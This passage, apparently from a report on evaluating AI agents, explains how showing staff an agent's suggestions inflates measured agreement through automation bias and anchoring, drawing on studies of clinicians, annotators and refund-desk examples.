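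The flying task is a laboratory exercise in which students used an aid from the 1990s. Language models add a complication because their wrong answers come with fluent reasons. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and for half of the doctors the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model.

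Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. These scores cover all six cases, so if the harm fell only on the three with errors, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice raising one group's scores rather than bad advice lowering the other's. The flying task can separate these effects because its unaided students faced the same events.

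Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A visible run that begins with simple returns, on which the agent is nearly always right, could build credibility in the same way before staff reach the harder claims.

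### Advice-taking and the weight of advice

Advice researchers mostly use one procedure, the judge-advisor experiment, as *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* explains. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate. The judge then sees an estimate from an advisor and gives a final answer, which may or may not differ from the first. The weight of advice is the part of the distance to the advice that the judge has covered:

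weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a clerk thinks the cracked kettle warrants a £6 refund, sees that the agent proposes £16, and settles on £9. The weight is (9 − 6) / (16 − 6) = 0.3. It is 0 if the clerk ignores the agent and 1 if the clerk adopts its figure. If the clerk's first figure is also £16, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so the measure covers only cases where the clerk's first figure differs from the agent's. The adoption rate has the same restriction.

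The usual benchmark is 0.5. Suppose the judge's estimate and the advice are both right on average, with independent errors of variance σ² and τ². A final answer that gives the advice a weight *w* has an error variance of (1 − *w*)²σ² + *w*²τ², which is smallest when

*w* = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

If the judge and the advisor are equally good, the best weight on the advice is 0.5 and the variance halves. If the advisor's variance is a quarter of the judge's, the best weight is 0.8.

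People usually give advice less weight than this. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) put the typical shift towards advice in earlier research at 30% to 35%. When the judge and advisor are equally accurate, a weight of 0.3 gives a variance of 0.58σ² instead of 0.5σ², so the judge still gets 84% of the available benefit. With the better advisor, the same weight gives 0.51σ² instead of 0.2σ². Discounting advice therefore loses more accuracy as the advisor improves. Researchers attribute the discounting partly to overconfidence and partly to egocentrism, since people know their own reasons and can only guess at the advisor's.

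Logg and colleagues tested whether people weigh advice differently when it comes from a machine. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and the true weight was 164 pounds. Some participants were told the advice came from other people, and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses. The mean weight of advice was 0.30 among participants told it came from people and 0.45 among those told it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation, and they found it again for forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction.

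Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when the human was worse, an effect known as algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues point out that the paper is often cited as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, although participants in its control conditions, who had not seen the mistakes, chose the algorithm more often than the human. The two papers' findings are compatible because people start out fairly willing to use an algorithm but judge its visible errors more harshly than their own.

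In a visible run that lasts several weeks, clerks may therefore adopt many of the agent's suggestions at first, then far fewer after they see it refuse a refund to someone whose parcel never arrived. The acceptance rate would drop even though the agent was no worse than on the first day. Two other results from Logg and colleagues are also relevant to experienced clerks. People's preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, and people who made forecasts for a living relied on it less than lay people did, which made the forecasters' answers less accurate.

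### Too little advice-taking or too much?

Advice researchers find that people move about a third of the way towards a good suggestion, which they consider too little. Automation bias researchers find that people follow most of an aid's wrong instructions, and studies of pre-filled answers, covered in the next section, also tend to find heavy adoption.

One explanation is that participants in a judge-advisor experiment make their own estimate before they see the advice, so someone who has already typed £6 has a position to defend. A clerk in a visible run opens a form showing £16 without having made an estimate. If so, people who see advice before making any estimate should end up closer to it than people who estimate first.

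*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) tested in five studies whether it matters if people see advice before or after making their own guess. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 605 people guessed a person's age from a photograph, with a small bonus for coming within three years. Half saw the advice before the photograph. The others guessed first, then saw the advice and could revise their guess. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, so it was a sensible answer, but participants thought it was one other person's guess.

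The people who saw the advice first ended up further from it than those who guessed first, which Rader and colleagues call the push-away effect. They thought less of the advice, were more likely to look for additional cues, and moved away from it in one direction or the other. Those who had guessed first often found the advice close to their own guess, took this as confirmation, and stayed where they were. Rader and colleagues also found the effect in classic anchoring set-ups when the anchor was a median answer.

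Bad advice had the opposite effect. In another experiment with 1,232 people, some received an extreme guess of a person's age, such as 20 or 60 for a 40-year-old man. People who saw such a guess before making their own stayed too close to it, which reduced their accuracy. Those who guessed first were harder to mislead and more accurate overall. Both groups did better than people who received no advice.

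So the first-estimate explanation holds for poor suggestions but not for ordinary ones. Showing the answer first makes clerks more likely to adopt the agent's odd answers, but it also raises *r* in the earlier formula, the share of would-be matches that the clerk abandons. The first effect raises the acceptance rate and the second lowers it, and the increase comes from the suggestions a company would least want its staff to adopt. People estimating an age can push away from a suggestion by a year or two, but a clerk who pushes away from "store credit" has to pick a different outcome. Push-away is probably rarer when the answers are categories, but the age experiments can't show whether it is.

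Some of the conflict between the two literatures arises because the weight of advice excludes people who agreed with the advice from the start, while the acceptance rate includes them. If blind agreement is 85%, no clerk abandons an answer that matches the agent's, and clerks adopt a third of the suggestions that differ from their own, visible agreement is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.33, or about 90%. That looks like heavy adoption, even though the clerks discount the agent as much as participants in advice experiments do.

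An average weight of 0.3 or 0.45 also includes people who copy the advice outright. In Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment, the weights in the algorithm group had a standard deviation of 0.37. Weights spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.29, so many participants must have been near the ends of the scale, some almost ignoring the advice and others almost copying it. A clerk choosing among five outcomes can't move a third of the way towards a suggestion, and either switches to it or doesn't.

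The main remaining difference is effort. In a judge-advisor experiment, the judge has to type a second answer anyway and has nothing else to do, so ignoring the advice takes no extra effort. The students in the flying task had to work a joystick, and had to look away from the target to check the panel. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as it becomes harder to verify an AI's output independently. A refund clerk with a queue and a pre-filled form is closer to the student with the joystick than to the person guessing ages. If the comparison holds, clerks should accept suggestions more often when the queue is longer, which a company could check in its own logs.

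### When following a suggestion is reasonable

The number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel gave no information about the answer, so any influence it had was an error. An agent's suggestion usually contains some information. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, describes anchoring as a heuristic that can backfire in some settings. In his example, someone bidding for a four-bedroom house starts from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjusts for the extra room. This is a decent strategy, but adjusting too little would be a mistake.

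Whether a refund clerk should switch to the agent's answer depends on which of them is more often right when they disagree. In the previous section's silent run, it was the clerk, so a clerk who knew only this should keep their own answer. The stronger agent at the end of that section was right in 280 of 330 disagreements, so a clerk working with it should switch nearly every time. A manager would be wrong to take that high adoption rate as proof of automation bias.

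Clerks have more to go on than the totals, because they can open the photograph and read the policy. One test is therefore to sort the suggestions that differ from the clerks' own answers into right and wrong ones, and see whether the clerks adopt fewer of the wrong ones. The two desks with suggestions in the earlier table had the same agreement rate, but only the clerks at the selective desk adopted fewer of the wrong suggestions.

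Real people usually pass this test, but only narrowly, as in the decisions that Berger and colleagues pooled. The students in the flying task responded correctly to 94% of the events on which the panel was right and followed it on 65% of those on which it was wrong. How much lower the second figure should be depends on what the students could have found out. The gauges were infallible and on the same screen, so a student who looked at them would have followed almost none of the wrong instructions.

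The test therefore works best when it also measures decisions made without the agent. An agent may go wrong mostly on requests that are hard for everyone, so a clerk who adopts its wrong answer might have made a different mistake alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included this comparison. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions. Incorrect support made them less accurate than they were without any, so the wrong suggestions replaced some correct answers that people would have given by themselves.

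People can also become more selective if something indicates which suggestions to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The doctors received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The result suggests that some of the errors in the earlier trial occurred because doctors didn't know which recommendations to check closely.

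A clerk who fails the test may still be acting sensibly, because checking takes time. Take the earlier figures of £40 for a mistake and 50p for a minute's review. If the agent is wrong on 50 requests in 1,000, its mistakes cost £2,000. Reviewing everything costs £500, which saves money if the clerks catch more than a quarter of the mistakes. If the agent is wrong on only five in 1,000, its mistakes cost £200, so clerks save the shop money by not checking, and they will adopt its five wrong suggestions as readily as the others. But they need to learn the agent's error rate from somewhere else, because once they stop checking, they would accept just as many suggestions from the agent that is wrong 50 times.

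## Experiments on labels and decisions: how much agreement rises

Psychology explains why a clerk might move towards a suggestion, but not how far a refund desk's agreement rate will rise once clerks can see the agent's answers. The nearest measurements come from annotation, in which people label texts so that researchers can train or test software on them. Choosing a topic for a paragraph resembles choosing one of five outcomes for a refund request. Annotation projects have also long saved time by having people correct a program's labels, which is similar to a visible run. None of the experiments below involved an agent working in a company's systems, so their figures apply to the refund desk only by analogy.

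### The system on the screen and systems like it

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied dependency parsing, in which an annotator records which other word each word in a sentence depends on, and how. In "the shop refunded me", "shop" depends on "refunded" as its subject. Programs called parsers do this automatically. Researchers score them by labelled attachment, the percentage of words for which the parser matches the human labels on both the other word and the type of dependency.

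The annotators were five MIT students with a background in linguistics. They had trained for two months and then spent five months labelling essays by learners of English, which the experiment also used. For each of 360 sentences, about 7,000 words in all, the researchers randomly assigned the students different jobs. One labelled the sentence from scratch, a second reviewed those labels, a third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser, and the fifth acted as judge. The students checking labels didn't know whether a person or a program had produced them, and had to remove a mark from each line they approved so that they couldn't approve a line by skipping it.

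| Human labels used as the yardstick | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made from scratch | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Made by correcting Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Made by correcting RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

Turbo and RBG agreed with the from-scratch labels almost equally often. Turbo's agreement was 2.13 points higher against labels made by correcting RBG's output, although the annotators had never seen Turbo's labels for those sentences. Both parsers had learned from the same collection of web texts, and they matched each other on 87% of words, more often than either matched the from-scratch labels. An annotator who left one of RBG's labels unchanged was therefore often keeping a label that Turbo had also chosen. Turbo's agreement rose a further 4.74 points when the annotators corrected its own output. Averaged over both parsers, agreement rose 2.5 points when annotators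 corrected the other parser's output, and another 3.9 when they corrected the parser's own.

Labelled attachment is a simple agreement rate, so the earlier formula for visible agreement applies. If reviewers kept every label they would have chosen anyway, the rise from 82.29 to 89.16 means they adopted Turbo's label in 39% of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen a different one. That is not far from the roughly one third found in research on advice.

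The bias towards the system shown matters most to a company choosing between agents. Suppose the shop shows its clerks agent A's suggestions, then uses the clerks' final answers to compare A with a competitor, B. In the parsing experiment, neither parser was better than the other, but Turbo led by 4.3 points on labels made by correcting Turbo's output, and RBG led by 3.5 points on labels made by correcting RBG's. Agent A would have the same kind of lead. If both agents run on similar language models, B would also score higher than it would against clerks who had worked alone, so the shop would overrate both agents, A more than B.

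A higher score doesn't have to mean worse labels, because a parser can draw attention to something that a tired annotator missed. Judges tested this by ranking the competing labels without knowing their origin. Where the from-scratch labels differed from the Turbo-based ones, judges preferred the from-scratch version 62% to 64% of the time, depending on the type of label. Against the RBG-based labels the range was 57% to 61%, and the 57% could be chance. So the parser-based labels were worse on balance, although judges preferred them in more than a third of the differences.

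Nearly all of the damage came from labels peculiar to a single parser. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed, the judges preferred the from-scratch label 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had proposed it, the judges preferred the from-scratch label 52% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the labels that several parsers agree on and label the rest from scratch.

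### When a language model makes the suggestions

Parsing has detailed guidelines and mostly one right answer. Language models now make suggestions on tasks with much more room for judgement, and agreement rises more on those tasks. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) gave four policy experts transcripts of hour-long interviews about AI policy in India. The experts chose one or more topics for each paragraph from a list of 20. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and a different one with suggestions from a January 2024 version of GPT-4. They were told to check the suggestions and correct them where necessary. One unaided expert and one assisted expert labelled each of the four transcripts.

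| Expert | Kappa with GPT-4, unaided | Kappa with GPT-4, suggestions shown | Words per minute, unaided | Words per minute, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | – | – |

Mean kappa rose from 0.439 to 0.715. Precision, here the share of GPT-4's labels that the expert also assigned, rose from 44.0% to 71.4%. Speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute, excluding the fourth expert, who was interrupted.

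The averages rest on four people who behaved very differently. The third expert's agreement with GPT-4 hardly changed, while the fourth's almost tripled. Some of this difference may come from the transcripts, because each expert worked on different texts with and without assistance. The rise was statistically significant by a wide margin, but the test counted paragraphs (176 in each condition) rather than experts, so it is little guide to how a fifth expert would behave. The table doesn't support the idea that the experts got faster by copying, since the third expert sped up the most and moved towards GPT-4 the least.

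GPT-4 influenced even the unaided condition, because it had helped to write the list of topics. In an earlier stage, two of the experts started from a draft by GPT-4 and settled on 12 topics, while the other two worked without it and settled on 27. All four then merged the lists into the final 20, of which GPT-4's draft covered 15. The experts added the other five, including policing and surveillance, which they defended firmly although it came up in only about 6% or 7% of paragraphs. Unaided experts who choose from a list that the model helped to write will probably agree with the model more than experts with a list of their own, so the experiment may understate the effect of suggestions. A shop could have the same problem if it lets the agent's draft define the refund categories before a silent run begins.

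*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 410 paid online workers. The main task was to match 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID and vaccination with 20 themes that community workers had drawn up. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some online workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels from GPT-4 (November 2023 version) as a line of text under the quote, as the same line with a note that the labels came from AI, or as answers already highlighted in the form.

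Showing suggestions raised the share of GPT-4's labels that the majority chose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on the display.

F1, the usual measure of a model's performance, also rose. It combines precision with recall, the share of the human labels that the model also found, and a perfect model scores 1. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against the assisted one. Llama 3.1 70B, a model with openly available weights, went from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw its own suggestions. The two models' labels scored 0.62 against each other, higher than either scored against the unaided crowd. The parsers benefited from each other's corrections in the same situation.

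Researchers often use majority votes to cancel out individual errors, but five people who have read the same suggestion no longer make independent errors. Of GPT-4's labels, 8% were also chosen by all five workers when they worked unaided, and 38% when the labels were already highlighted in the form. A manager who saw clerks agree that often would reasonably conclude that the cases were easy, even if the agreement came from the suggestions.

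The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the people in the conversations. Unaided workers found "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotes, the fewest for any personal motive for vaccination. Workers who saw GPT-4's text suggestions found it in 19, tied with the second most common motive. The equivalent at the refund desk would be a visible run in which store credit becomes a common outcome and the shop revises its forecasts to match.

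Careless clicking doesn't explain these results well. The workers failed about 12% of the hidden comprehension checks, and the rate did not change significantly when they had suggestions. Those who saw GPT-4's labels spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote, compared with an average of 54 seconds for unaided workers, although they also had to rate the suggestions.

GPT-4's score rose by two thirds although the model itself did not change. The experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse, because it had no independent right answers and the workers agreed only moderately among themselves about the themes.

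### When the suggestions are good

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known counter-evidence. In the study, 21 students labelled tweets as unrelated to government COVID measures, neutral comment on them, support or opposition. One group of seven had no suggestions. A second saw suggestions from a German version of BERT, a small language model by today's standards, trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. A third saw suggestions from a model that kept learning from each student's answers.

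The students corrected many suggestions. The second group accepted 73% of them in the first round and 72% in the second, and the third group accepted 68% and then 69%. The second group changed 99 suggestions from "comment" to "unrelated", often because the model had reacted to a word such as "measures" in a tweet about something else. Beck and colleagues conclude that the students remained critical.

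Stable acceptance shows that the students' trust didn't grow over 200 tweets, but no acceptance rate shows how often they would have chosen the suggested label on their own.

The researchers had expert labels for 60 control tweets. Unaided students labelled 71% of these correctly, and their agreement with one another gave a kappa of 0.48. Students who saw the fixed model's suggestions labelled 91% correctly, with a kappa of 0.78. The suggestions clearly had a strong influence, and they improved accuracy because 97% of them were correct. However, the control tweets came from the 200 used to train the model, and a model of this type was right on only 68% of expert-labelled tweets held back from training. The students' large gain in accuracy was therefore measured on tweets where the suggestions were unusually good. There is no comparable test of accuracy on the new tweets, where the model was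 weaker.

The researchers excluded one student, who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost everything. That makes sense in a study of annotation quality, but a company doing a visible run would normally count such a clerk's acceptances in the total.

A stronger program also seems to remove the loss of quality that the parsing experiment found. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), four annotators analysed Czech sentences, working from scratch on some texts and correcting a parser's output on others. The parser alone was right on about 91% of words, compared with 82% for the parsers in the MIT experiment, though scores for different languages and label sets are only roughly comparable. The annotators' labelled attachment score was 95.0 when they corrected the parser and 94.5 when they started from scratch, and the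 difference was well within the margin of error. Correcting was faster and produced more consistent labels. Both parsing experiments are consistent with the refund desk arithmetic, where copying lowered the clerks' total only because the agent was right less often than they were.

One small pilot found almost no rise. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators agreed with a language model's sentiment and emotion labels 70% to 80% of the time when they could see them, and only slightly less when they couldn't. Working without the labels took about 50% longer, so the researchers showed them for the rest of the project. With two annotators and 40 text fragments, the pilot could detect only a large effect. The decision to show the labels is typical, because people notice the time saved immediately but not a shift in the labels.

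### What makes the rise larger or smaller

The experiments use different measures, and the formula for visible agreement doesn't apply directly to kappa, F1 or majority votes. The results can be compared roughly by how much of the gap between the unaided figure and a perfect score closes when people see suggestions.

| Experiment | Measure | Unaided | With suggestions | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
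| Berzak and colleagues | Turbo's labelled attachment | 82.3 | 89.2 | 39% |
| Choi and colleagues | Experts' kappa with GPT-4 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 49% |
| Schroeder and colleagues | GPT-4's F1 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 60% |
| Beck and colleagues | Students' accuracy on control tweets | 71% | 91% | 69% |

The share is smallest for annotators with months of practice and strict guidelines, and larger for online workers and untrained students. The experiments also differ in language, system and measure, so this is only weak evidence that training and clear rules help.

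The effect of uncertainty has more direct support. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered first, rated their confidence from one to five, and then saw the AI's answer. The analysis covers 206 cases from 27 participants in which the two answers differed, so it measures the adoption rate as defined here. People took the AI's answer in 82% of the cases where they had been least confident and 36% where they had been most confident. The researchers thought of this analysis after the experiment, and the sample is small, but the gap is wide. If the same pattern held at the refund desk, clerks would adopt the agent's answer most readily on the awkward claims, where the shop has most reason to want a second opinion.

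The same tendency appears in individual themes of the crowd experiment. On "discussion of the post-pandemic future", GPT-4 scored 0.81 against both the unaided and the assisted majority. On "trust, rapport and relationships", it scored 0.28 against the unaided majority and 0.82 against the assisted one. With suggestions shown, GPT-4 appeared to handle both themes equally well, although people working alone rarely agreed with it about the second. A shop that takes the standard precaution of breaking its acceptance rate down by kind of request could therefore still miss the categories in which clerks working alone would disagree with the agent. The breakdown is much more informative in a silent run.

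Expertise is a less reliable protection. Beck and colleagues cite several earlier studies that showed suggestions to expert annotators and found no bias. But the four people who moved so far towards GPT-4 were policy experts, one of them a specialist on India. Even an expert is left uncertain when there is no fixed rule for whether a paragraph is about "policy institutions". An experienced refund clerk is probably hard to sway on whether a return is within 30 days, and easier to sway on whether a cracked lid deserves a partial refund or store credit.

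The way a company displays suggestions also changes the acceptance rate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on AI advice that combined several kinds of input. The researchers varied how much detail the display gave, while the AI was right in 75% of trials throughout. People followed correct advice 67.8% of the time with the plainest display and 77.4% with the most detailed one, but they overrode wrong advice less often, 35.4% of the time instead of 43.8%. Total acceptance therefore rose from about 65% to 74%, although people got no better at telling good advice from bad. Their final answers improved from 62% correct to 67% because most of the advice was right. If a company redesigned its suggestion box in the middle of a visible run, that change alone could push its agent past a 70% acceptance gate.

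The timing of suggestions may also matter. During a pilot for *SciPaths* (2026), a dataset about how scientific discoveries build on earlier work, some annotators consulted language models but had to draft their own answer first. Pairs of annotators agreed about equally often with and without the models' help. The pilot was small and meant to check the procedure, so it is weak evidence that drafting first prevents the effect. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset on who is speaking in a text, also revealed the model's labels only after people had made their own, and cited both language-model experiments above as the reason. The model's labels included some that the annotators had missed.

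All of these measurements of labels come from old systems. The parsers date from about 2013 and 2014, and GPT-4's suggestions come from versions of late 2023 and early 2024. Even the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled in 2026 come mostly from experiments published between 2019 and 2024. No controlled experiment from 2026 seems to have repeated the crowd study with a current model. Recent annotation projects tend to cite the effect and design their procedures to avoid it.

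A stronger model should leave less room for agreement to rise, because people working alone would already match it more often. If 90% of a clerk's answers match the agent's without suggestions, showing suggestions can add at most ten percentage points. But a stronger model's remaining errors are likely to be harder to notice, and on questions of judgement the model won't necessarily match what staff would decide. The size of the rise at a particular company today is therefore uncertain, and the company would have to measure it.

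### Incorporation bias

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have long called part of this problem incorporation bias. They compare the test under study (the index test) with a reference standard, the best available way of finding out who has the disease. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, incorporation bias arises when the index test is part of the reference standard, and it makes the test look more accurate than it is.

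*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives a simple example. Suppose researchers want to know whether a hand X-ray can predict that a broken finger will need surgery, and they count a prediction as right if the surgeon operated. The surgeon looked at the X-ray, along with MRI scans and the patient's history, before deciding, so the X-ray influenced the result used to check it. In a visible run, the agent's suggestion can likewise influence the clerk's final decision, which is then used to check the suggestion.

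Diagnostic review bias is a related problem in which the reference standard is a separate test, but the person interpreting it already knows the index test's result and may search harder for signs that confirm it. The radiology guide's example is a study that compared ultrasound of the veins with venography, a type of X-ray, without stating whether the people reading the venograms knew the ultrasound results. A visible run can have both biases. A clerk who reads "Suggested: store credit" and then studies the photograph for signs that the customer dropped the kettle is like someone who reads a venogram already knowing the ultrasound result. If the form opens with store credit already selected and the clerk presses "Confirm", the agent's answer becomes the reference standard.

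Research on search engines offers an even purer case. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared several ways of judging which passages are relevant to a query, in order to rank competing search systems. Professional assessors judged some passages without help. For others, they saw a language model's judgements and edited them. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) quotes the finding that this editing did not seem to bring the results closer to those of fully manual judging. If the assessors had been restoring the answers that people give unaided, the editing would probably have brought the results closer.

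The critique also points out that one competing team deliberately used a language model's relevance judgements as the last step of its search system. If a similar model supplies the reference standard, it grades output very like its own. The same could happen at the refund desk if one vendor's agent is judged against another's and both are built on the same language model.

Hiding the agent's output makes the clerk's answer an independent reference, but the answer can still be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, treats independence and correctness as separate properties. A dentist can read a three-dimensional scan without seeing the X-ray that the AI analysed, which makes the reading independent, but the scan detects only about 90% of the disease that tissue samples confirm.

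Judging independently can even lower accuracy. The protocol for *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a trial of two kinds of bowel scan, describes this problem for the expert panel that decides what each patient has. The panel may give the scans under study too much weight if it sees them, but may get the diagnosis wrong for lack of information if it doesn't. Similarly, a clerk who can't see that the agent has found an earlier refund for the same kettle may decide wrongly for lack of information. The panel could form an opinion before seeing the scans, but the protocol rejects this as too slow and costly on the trial's scale.

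The dental review adds that a dependent reference is acceptable for some claims and not others. If dentists label an X-ray and a model analyses the same X-ray, researchers can fairly report how often the model agrees with the dentists' reading of the image, but not how often it detects disease. Similarly, researchers can fairly report from a visible run that clerks accepted 80% of the agent's suggestions, but not that the agent is 80% accurate.

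## When the suggestion is a draft: editing instead of writing

After choosing an outcome, a refund clerk still has to write to the customer, and many agents draft that message too. Drafts are much harder to compare than outcomes. When the clerk and the agent each pick an outcome from a list of five, their choices either match or they don't. But two clerks who both grant £8 for the cracked kettle will write different emails, and both may be fine.

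Suppose a clerk changes three words of the agent's draft and sends it. The log entry is the same whether the draft was excellent, the draft was worse than the clerk's own reply would have been but tolerable with a long queue waiting, or the clerk corrected the customer's name in the first line and read no further.

### Edit distance

The usual way to compare a draft with the message that was sent is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the text gives a rate. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and lists edit distance among the common measures. Translators use a version called the human-targeted translation edit rate, which also counts moving a phrase as an edit (*DivEMT*, 2022).

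Suppose the refund agent drafts this reply:

"Thank you for your message and the photograph. I am sorry that your kettle arrived with a cracked lid. We will refund £8 to your card within five working days. You will need to send the kettle back to us."

The last sentence of the 40-word draft is wrong, because the shop lets customers keep cheap items that arrive damaged. The table shows what different clerks might do with the draft.

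| What the clerk does | Words edited | Share of the draft accepted | Is the reply right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it unread | 0 | 100% | No |
| Inserts "not" after "You will" | 1 | 97.5% | Yes |
| Shortens the apology to "Sorry about the cracked lid" and misses the error | 8 | 80% | No |
| Deletes the last sentence | 10 | 75% | Yes |

Edit distance is a fair measure of typing, but as a measure of quality it treats every word as equally important and an unread draft as perfect. A draft with a quarter of its sentences wrong scores 97.5% if a clerk fixes it and 100% if nobody notices the errors. A clerk who changes the apology only because they dislike it makes eight times as many edits as one whose correction saves the customer a trip to the post office. *DivEMT* explicitly equates unedited with correct, describing machine-translated sentences that translators left unchanged as "error-less".

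When staff haven't seen the draft, edit distance has the opposite fault and can make a good draft look poor. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' drafts with replies that clinicians had written to patients without seeing the drafts. A model trained for the purpose matched the sentences of each draft to those of the clinician's reply and estimated how much the clinician would have had to add and delete. The best drafting models would have cut the editing by 25% to 26%. The researchers also had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treated each clinician's reply as a draft for the others. A colleague's reply would have cut the editing by 24%.

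A silent run scored this way would therefore make a good agent appear to get three quarters of every reply wrong. The same agent could score above 90% in a visible run, because clerks leave most acceptable wording unchanged.

### Doctors who edit drafts

Doctors' replies to patients are the best-studied case of this kind. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024), six radiation oncologists in Boston worked on 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Each doctor first answered 26 messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's draft replies to 26 messages until they were fit to send. The doctors were not told who or what had written the drafts.

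The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. More importantly, the edited replies were also closer to the drafts in content. Two other doctors drew up ten categories of content, such as telling the patient to come in urgently or explaining how to manage a symptom at home, and the team marked which categories each reply contained. The mix in the edited replies was statistically indistinguishable from the mix in the drafts and clearly different from that in the doctors' own replies. Doctors working alone more often told patients to come in for an examination or said what they would do next. The drafts had more education, self-care advice and instructions on what to do if things got worse.

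The drafts affected what doctors advised as well as how they worded it. Chen and colleagues suspect that automation bias and anchoring led the doctors to adopt GPT-4's assessment of the patient, although the drafts were meant to help them express their own. The doctors also agreed with one another far more when they had drafts, as one would expect of people who start from the same text. The mean kappa for the content of their replies rose from 0.10 to 0.52.

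The study used six doctors and invented patients. Every doctor wrote unaided first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the second stage, but neither is likely to explain why the replies in that stage were nearly five times as long. It is less clear whether patients would have been worse off. The doctors said the drafts made them more efficient in 77% of their assessments, but judged that the drafts risked severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and death in one, mostly because GPT-4 had misjudged how urgent the problem was.

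*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) made a more balanced comparison between editing drafts and writing from scratch. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, different surgeons used different methods: writing in a blank box, editing a draft from GPT-4o, or telling the model what to change. The order of the methods varied between surgeons, and other surgeons rated the answers without knowing which method had been used.

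The surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. The surgeon who reviewed it would have told them to wait two weeks, but he left it because it was "not completely wrong". His disagreement does not appear in the log. Similarly, a clerk at the refund desk who would have offered £6 might leave the agent's £8 in place.

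The raters nevertheless preferred the answers that had started as drafts, finding them more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. They rarely gave a rating of harmful, doing so 14 times for answers written from scratch and seven times for edited drafts. Some of the advantage in completeness must come from length, because the surgeons' own answers averaged 90 characters and the edited drafts 335. The surgeons found typing from scratch cumbersome and worried about forgetting something. Accepting a draft may have been the sensible choice for most of these questions, even though the acceptance rate can't show it.

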